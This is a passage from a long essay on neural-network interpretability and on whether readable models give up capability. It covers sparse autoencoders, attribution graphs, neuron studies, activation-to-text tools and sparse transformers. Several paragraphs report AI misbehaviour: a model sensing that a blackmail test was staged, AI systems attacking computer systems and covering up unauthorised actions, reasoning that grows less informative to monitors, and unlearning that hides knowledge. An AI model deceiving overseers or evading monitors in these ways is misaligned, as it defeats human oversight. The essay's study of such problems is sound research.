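| French and tires | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, it is recovered perfectly. When two are active, they interfere and are each recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. With more features, interference can also produce false readings. Scott Alexander's 2023 post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that store five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might be read as "apple".

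Whether this is worth doing depends on how often features occur together. Let each feature be present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and measure the damage by the total squared error. A network that gave French and tires a neuron each and ignored contracts would have an average error of $p$. With all three in superposition, the average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

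If each feature appears in one text in a hundred, superposition reduces the error by a factor of about 66. If each appears in half of all texts, it slightly increases the error. Most properties of text are rare, so training tends to favour superposition. Real networks also have many more dimensions than the example. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the example, so very many features can fit with little interference.

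But someone watching neuron A would see it rise for French and fall for both tires and contracts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it has several apparently unrelated meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo superposition. They run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activity $h$ at one layer, which is a list of thousands of numbers for each token. The autoencoder converts this into a much longer list $f$, which may have millions of entries, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

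$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to lower

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second charges for every feature in use, so for any one token most of $f$ is zero.

That penalty picks out meaningful directions. In the example above, the activity (1, 0) could mean French at strength 1, or French at strength $1+t$ with tires and contracts at strength $t$ each, since those two cancel the extra French. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first reading and $\lambda(1+3t)$ for the second, so training favours the first. Locatello and colleagues had proved that unlabelled data cannot settle such ambiguities unless the designer makes some assumption. Here the designer assumes that features are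 rare.

Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. To test the name, they raise the feature's value and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them became active on the text they tried. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they increased its activation far enough, the model described itself as the bridge. Few people had expected the method to work on a commercial model.

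The features did not cover everything, though. Researchers measure coverage by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity. Templeton and colleagues reached at least 0.65, which leaves up to 35% of the variance in that layer unexplained. Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. The missing part also matters to behaviour. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activity that a 16-million-feature autoencoder had rebuilt, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

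Closer study was discouraging. Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) reports that teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. The maps mostly did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. Autoencoders even find features that score well on the usual summary measures in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a high score doesn't prove that the network learned the features.

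### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows what a network represents at one layer, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs to trace those steps for one prompt at a time.

The researchers first train a large set of sparse features to stand in for the network's neurons, 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature responds to the activity at one layer and contributes to later ones. They then run the prompt and hold fixed which earlier words each word draws on. One feature's influence on another is then simply the first feature's strength times a fixed weight. Wherever the stand-in differs from the real network, they add an error node to make up the difference. Finally, they remove whatever contributes little to the answer, group similar features, and check the resulting explanation by suppressing features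 in the real network.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step rather than just memorising the answer.

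These graphs leave out a lot. The most accurate stand-in, running without error nodes, chose the same next token as the real model only about half the time. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph also can't explain why the network drew on one word rather than another. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to work through.

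### The arithmetic of inspection

Suppose that some future autoencoder explained everything and produced ten million clean features. At a minute each, one person would need

$$\frac{10^7 \text{ minutes}}{60 \times 2000 \text{ minutes a year}} \approx 83 \text{ years}$$

of full-time work to look at them all. That is about 4% of the labour that went into Cyc, so size alone would not put the labels out of reach.

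The interactions are another matter. Any feature might affect any other, which gives $10^7 \times 10^7 = 10^{14}$ pairs, or a hundred trillion. Checking those at a minute each would take about 830 million person-years. Most pairs presumably never interact. If each feature had strong links to a hundred others, there would be a billion links to check, and the work would take 8,300 person-years, or roughly four Cycs. The feasibility of reading a network by hand therefore depends much more on how sparsely its parts are connected than on how many parts there are. (For this reason some researchers train networks in which most weights are zero.)

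At a tenth of a cent per machine check, checking ten million labels would cost $10,000, and checking a billion links would cost $1 million. Checking every pair of features would still cost $100 billion, and checking combinations of three would be far beyond any budget.

People would also have to check the machine's labels. They could estimate the overall error rate quite well by examining a random sample of 1,000. But if ten of the ten million features were involved in some dangerous behaviour, there would be only about one chance in a thousand that the sample included any of them. A low error rate in the sample therefore wouldn't show that those ten were labelled correctly.

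### Automated reading, neuron by neuron

In 2023, in the first large attempt at automated reading, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that the explanation captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Results like this led much of the field to give up on neurons and study autoencoder features instead.

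Nick Cammarata, who launched that project, now thinks the field gave up too soon. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) re-examines the best-known polysemantic neuron, which is in the image network InceptionV1 and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. On his account, most neurons that appear to respond to a mixture of things learned one thing first and then branched out to related things. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

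Cammarata also reports that design changes engineers made to help deep layers learn unintentionally made the neurons readable. In the last layer of InceptionV1, almost no neurons were readable before these changes and 99 to 100% were afterward, with the same model size and training data. This is evidence against the second conclusion, that transparency reduces capability, at least for image networks of that size.

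His figures for language models are preliminary. He used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. In 2023 a neuron counted only if its explanation predicted most of the variation in its activity, while the new figures count neurons that seem to have one main job. The meanings can be quite elaborate. One neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks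 Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", in a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

A stricter test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in plain language. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since most random passages have nothing to do with any particular neuron. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted values that a model had guessed from the description. When the neuron was firing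 strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it.

Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers (layers split into blocks, only some of which process each token) raised its loss by just 2.9%. The more strongly a neuron fired, the more the model depended on it and the better the description fitted. This suggests that only a small share of possible interactions matters on any one occasion, so there may be less to inspect. However, the loss is an average, so removing a behaviour that appears once in a million passages would hardly affect it.

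Other groups have reached similar conclusions about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so researchers can trace circuits without first training a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version of the lens that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

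One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, helps the model produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also confirmed that facts are spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts. An engineer still can't find everything a network knows about tires in one place, but could find it in several places and make sense of each.

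It is less clear how useful this is for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more helpful for testing "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead.

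Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. This is the problem of pairs again, and a correct label for each neuron would not solve it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron results apply to those companies' models.

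### Translating activity into text

Another approach gives up on naming parts and asks a model to describe the activity as a whole. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity $h$ at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activity. They train the pair together to reduce the average of

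$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. A description therefore earns a good score only if it contains information about $h$.

That formula doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which was enough to explain 30 to 40% of the variance. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from normal language. By the end of training, the descriptions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in that layer, so at least a fifth is missing from the text even when the tool works well.

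In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model persistently represented the user as really a Russian speaker, well before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

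Nobody can look up the true meaning of a pattern of activity, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions indirectly. They paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructor still recovered the activity almost as well, which is evidence against the descriptions relying on a private code. They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed every rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

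Researchers also checked the descriptions with other interpretability tools. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum that came to 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

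The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. More worryingly, the researchers can catch these errors only because they have the passage, and they have nothing similar for checking descriptions of what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is itself a black box and could infer things that the activity doesn't contain.

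The researchers used the tool to look for signs that a model knew it was being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions included the thought that the scenario felt constructed. To check whether such readings were trustworthy, the researchers made the scenarios more or less realistic. The readings became less common as realism increased. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. This is decent evidence that the tool detects something real, though it can't confirm any single reading.

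The main limitation for premise 4 is that these descriptions cover only what a model represents at one moment. They make its reasoning on a given occasion easier to follow, but they don't list everything it has learned. Someone who read every description from a million conversations might still not know what the model would do in a situation that none of them contained.

### Whether a short description exists

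Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording stated the sceptical view clearly in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They contrasted short training code with enormous learned content, as Byrnes later did, and concluded that we may understand how a network learns without being able to compress what it has learned into anything a person could follow. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do better to look for the rules of learning and development than for the meaning of particular connections.

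A related worry is that as a system grows, accurate explanations of it become too complicated to be useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. That people built them is a weak reason, since people wrote the training code but not what the networks learned. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) stresses a better one, which is that researchers can record everything that happens in a network and repeat any experiment as often as they like. No biologist can do this with a brain.

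Lillicrap and Kording may well be right about compression, but premise 4 could still be false, because people might be able to read a network one part at a time, as they read Wikipedia. The sceptics' case is stronger if the parts depend on one another so heavily that no small set of them explains anything. The evidence on this is mixed. The Goodfire results suggest that a few strong activations produce most of the effect, while attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of only about one prompt in four.

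Optimists say that "inscrutable" describes our current knowledge, not the networks themselves. Cammarata, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls polysemanticity "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". For example, researchers regarded his V-shape detector neuron as a muddle for years, then made sense of it without any change to the network. He also argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that understanding each neuron helps explain its neighbours. If so, premise 4 is partly wrong about the effect of size, since the work needed to understand each part would fall as models grew.

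Some puzzling neurons have turned out to be simple, but the rest may not. Chris Olah, who leads much of Anthropic's work on the subject, has said that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, 2026). Goodfire concedes in its own essay that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain.

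### The laboratories change course

Two of the largest interpretability groups no longer aim mainly for complete understanding of networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

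This is partly because the original goal proved difficult, while translating activity into text is going better. But Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did these things. Monitoring from the outside is also getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

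A team can reasonably drop an achievable goal because it would take too long, so these decisions are only weak evidence that networks can't be read in full. They are better evidence that the people with the best access to frontier models don't expect a complete account soon enough to rely on it. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no clear success story for interpretability in safety, but the case of the Russian answers comes close. Anthropic now runs monitors based on partial interpretability tools in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

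## What readable models give up in capability

The claim that transparency costs capability is easier to test once it has a precise form. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget $B$ for building and running a model, and some agreed measure of readability. For each level of readability $r$, the frontier is the best capability the budget can buy:

$$F_B(r) = \max \{\, \text{capability}(M) : \text{readability}(M) \ge r,\ \text{cost}(M) \le B \,\}$$

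$F_B(r)$ cannot rise as $r$ rises, because any model that meets a strict standard of readability also meets the looser ones. So the debate about the trade-off is about how far the frontier stays flat, how steeply it then falls, and how much a bigger budget raises it.

A readable model might be less capable than an opaque one for any of three reasons. There might be a limit in principle, which no amount of resources could overcome. The readable model might be able to match the opaque one, but only with far more computing, say fifty times as much. Or people may not have tried hard enough, so that existing readable models perform well below what is possible. The second conclusion of the argument for opacity requires a limit in principle, although a large enough need for extra computing would have much the same effect on what companies build. It is often hard to tell which reason explains a gap,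 because experiments compare only models that somebody has built. Lack of effort is a serious possibility, since engineers have spent far more time tuning ordinary networks than readable ones.

### Decisions made from tables

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks readable models give up little or no accuracy on a large class of practical problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She pointed out that a well-known graph of the trade-off, from a funding announcement by the US military research agency DARPA, was fictional. She wrote that such smooth trade-offs are unusual when a model's inputs are meaningful variables, and that belief in them had led many researchers not to try building a readable model.

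One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues found that three rules did about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. The rules predict another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

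Her explanation is that many different models are often almost equally accurate. If $f^*$ is the most accurate model available, the set of good models is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : \text{loss}(f) \le \text{loss}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the effect its name. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

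Noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. Suppose a loan application contains only part of what determines repayment, so even the best possible model is right 75% of the time. On 10,000 test cases, chance alone would typically move a model's score by about 0.4 percentage points, and a great many models could fall within that range. A complicated model's extra detail can't make up for the information missing from the application.

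*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts a case from the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac. Hoadley, a researcher there, told Breiman that every model using between 27 and 36 characteristics of a borrower did equally well on the test sample. A colleague had earlier tried a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, but the added complexity brought no improvement. The readable models did slightly better than the black boxes, possibly because people could find and fix a readable model's faults. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests that people still expect a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity because engineers write one into training objectives and then assume that the finished models must involve it too.

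Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using macro F1, an accuracy score that gives every category equal weight. The best black box beat both logistic regression and a single decision tree on all seven, by 1.5 to 19 points. The paper's proposed method, a small neural network made readable with a sparse autoencoder, trailed the best black box by only 0.4 to 6.4 points on six datasets and was very slightly ahead on the seventh. It did essentially no worse than an ordinary neural network. Most of the remaining gap was between neural networks and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

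In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were best at predicting quantities. The first learn a separate curve for each variable and add up the results, while the second searches for a formula. Methods that explicitly looked for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train, so readability can require more computing even where it doesn't reduce accuracy.

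Additive models, which add up separate curves, work badly when variables matter mainly in combination. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) notes that even additive models built from neural networks often lag behind XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose performance where complex interactions dominate, but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. So on tabular data, readable models seem to give up little or no performance in many cases, but not all.

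### Why text and images are different

When data comes in a table, people have already done much of the work of choosing concepts before training starts. Somebody decided, for example, that "number of prior offences" was worth recording and labelled the column. A photograph, by contrast, is millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually, and a word's meaning can depend on the other words in its sentence.

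Even two words can defeat an additive model. Suppose it has to tell praise from criticism in "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". It gives a score $f$ for whether "not" is present and a score $g$ for the adjective, and predicts praise when the total is positive. To get the two kinds of praise right, it needs

$$f(\text{absent}) + g(\text{good}) > 0, \qquad f(\text{present}) + g(\text{bad}) > 0$$

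and to get the two kinds of criticism right, it needs

$$f(\text{absent}) + g(\text{bad}) < 0, \qquad f(\text{present}) + g(\text{good}) < 0$$

Adding the first pair of conditions shows that the sum of all four scores is positive, and adding the second pair shows that it is negative, so no choice of scores meets all four conditions. A designer can add a term for "not bad", but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and many meanings depend on more than two words.

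The argument from many good models is also weaker for raw text and images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well. They often do on tables, but neural networks are far ahead of everything else on raw text and images, so there is little reason to expect a simple model to match them. If premise 1 is right, a short list of rules could never hold enough knowledge to do so.

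But a good model could be both large and readable. In the tire example, one of the infinitely many equivalent networks keeps brightness and size in separate numbers. That network is readable and performs as well as the others, but it is hard to find. Nobody has shown that a whole language model has a readable equivalent, but the example is a reason to doubt that readable models must, in principle, be less capable.

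Rudin was also more cautious about vision. She said that interpretability is much harder to define there, and claimed only that some forms of it need not reduce accuracy. A common approach to interpretable vision is the concept bottleneck model, which first identifies the human concepts that apply to a picture, such as "striped" or "has wings", and then uses only those to name what is in it. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that such models often perform worse than black boxes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the bottleneck may discard useful information that no concept on the list covers.

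### Networks with almost all their weights at zero

The most thorough attempt to train a readable language model without giving it a list of concepts came from OpenAI in November 2025. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all of their weights to be zero. After each ordinary training update $\Delta W$ to a block of weights $W$, they kept only the $k$ largest entries, ignoring sign:

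$$W \leftarrow \text{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

They started with all the weights in use and gradually lowered $k$, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in use. They also allowed only about a quarter of the values passing through the network to be non-zero at once.

A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, so the network can spread a concept over many neurons and still have connections to spare. When connections are scarce, spreading a concept uses up connections that the network needs for something else. Limiting connections therefore discourages superposition, though it doesn't determine which concepts the network learns.

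To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to continue with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the model outside the circuit was frozen at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

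Circuits in the sparse model were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general Python code. The sparse model maintained its performance on the task when everything outside the circuit was removed, but did much worse when only the circuit was deleted.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 edges (the non-zero weights between them). It works like this:

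1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head looks back from the end of the string. It uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look and the second neuron's signal to decide what to copy.
3. The copied value is positive or negative, and its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

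In the second step, the head gives each earlier token $j$ a share of its attention

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

and outputs $\sum_j a_j v_j$. The key $k_j$ is the "any quotation mark" signal, the value $v_j$ is the "which kind" signal, and $q$ is a positive constant. Suppose $q k_j$ is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for ten other tokens. The mark then gets $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or 94%, of the attention, so the output is about 0.94 for a double mark with $v_j = 1$ and −0.94 for a single mark with $v_j = -1$. The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that it uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone might have been able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

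Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model measured what share of the preceding tokens were opening brackets. Two brackets among 20 tokens give the same share as one among 10, so a long nested list should look like a short flat one. When they tested this, the model did start closing long nested lists with one bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment could also make it close a flat list with two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too. The researchers found the fault by reading the mechanism instead of waiting for it to show up in use, which is the sort of benefit people want from transparency.

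The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they looked simple. The bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the model, even without some of its supporting parts. For harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are good at multiplying full blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered through them. Gao and colleagues judged that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best AI systems. They hope to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, and to look in larger systems for the mechanisms they find in the readable ones.

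Their results also show that the trade-off between readability and capability can improve with model size. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made circuits simpler and predictions better. The larger model has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and readable. If the trend continued, it would be evidence against a limit in principle, because larger models would keep improving on both measures.

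Keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was difficult in 2025, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it still is. Training on more text didn't solve the problem, because it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

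### How readable the sparse models are

A small circuit for a chosen task leaves most of the network unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore sampled non-zero weights without choosing a task. The researchers set a weight to zero, found the passages where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "inside a number that starts with 2". The rule was written as a small program, so they could test it by restoring the weight only where the rule applied.

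If $\Delta$ is the total damage from removing the weight and $D$ is the damage that remains after restoring it in those places, the rule recovers

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D}{\Delta}$$

A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would recover all the damage. The researchers then repeated the test on new text, and for a stricter score they required a weight to pass reliably across ten new samples.

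| Model | Weights passing on new text | Passing reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, children's stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, children's stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, mixed text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, as listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives pass rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on children's stories, because they share a design. Between those two, sparsity nearly doubled the pass rate and raised the stricter pass rate about sixfold. But most of the non-zero weights in every model failed, and a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what it does.

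The small circuits may also misrepresent what the model does. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication on ordinary English text, which mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search for circuits could also find ones for things the model doesn't do. One test used a nonsensical task in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

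In another test, the full model gave the correct choice between "him" and "her" an average probability of 81%, even when both people in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the circuits extracted from it got nearly all of those sentences wrong, because the search had used only sentences about a man and a woman and had found circuits that relied on a shortcut. Some nodes also represented something different in the circuit than in the full model.

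These results count against the search method more than against sparse training. The replication also set the deleted parts to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Still, if some of the small circuits are wrong, the figure of 16 overstates how much easier the models are to understand. The correct prediction about long lists is better evidence because it was about the complete model.

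### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Other groups have since tried constraints that reduce capability less. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took finished models of up to 7 billion parameters and continued training them to use as few attention links between words as possible while keeping the loss at its original level. The models ended up using about 0.4% of the links. So, at least for attention, ordinary training produces many connections that a model can do without, and a model can be made more readable, up to a point, without raising its loss. Having fewer links makes it easier to see which words a model draws on, but doesn't show what it does with them.

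In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited neuron activity instead of weights. Each of the five layers in their model has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 may be active for any one token. They had a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to guess which passages would activate it, where random guessing would score 50%. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for this model's neurons, compared with 60.5% for those of an ordinary model with the same loss. A typical prediction depended on about 12 neurons.

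Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure the cost, and found that the loss followed

$$L \approx 1.70 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the layers relative to a fixed unit and $K$ is the number of neurons allowed to be active. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 takes layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. The full price is higher, since the ordinary model with equal loss had layers one-eighth as wide. Even eight times is a long way below 100, but these are tiny models that write simple children's stories, and the formula may not hold for larger ones.

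Researchers can also leave ordinary training alone and look for a sparse description afterwards. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, pursue the same goal by breaking down the weights of existing models, partly to avoid training a second one.

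### Language models with named concepts

A concept bottleneck gives the network labels before it starts learning. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has scaled this idea up to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling fills in missing words a block at a time instead of always predicting the next one, but Guide Labs has also tested its concept design on ordinary language models.

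In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) first built the company's list of concepts, using software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merge them into about 33,000 concepts. A second program then marked which of these concepts appeared in each of 11 billion passages of training text. In a small blind test, people rated how well labels fitted groups of related words. The machine's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50. So machines can now supply labels in very large numbers, which weakens premise 3 wherever the model uses a concept on the list.

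In an ordinary language model, the last layer's activity $h$ directly determines the score of each possible next word. Steerling first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

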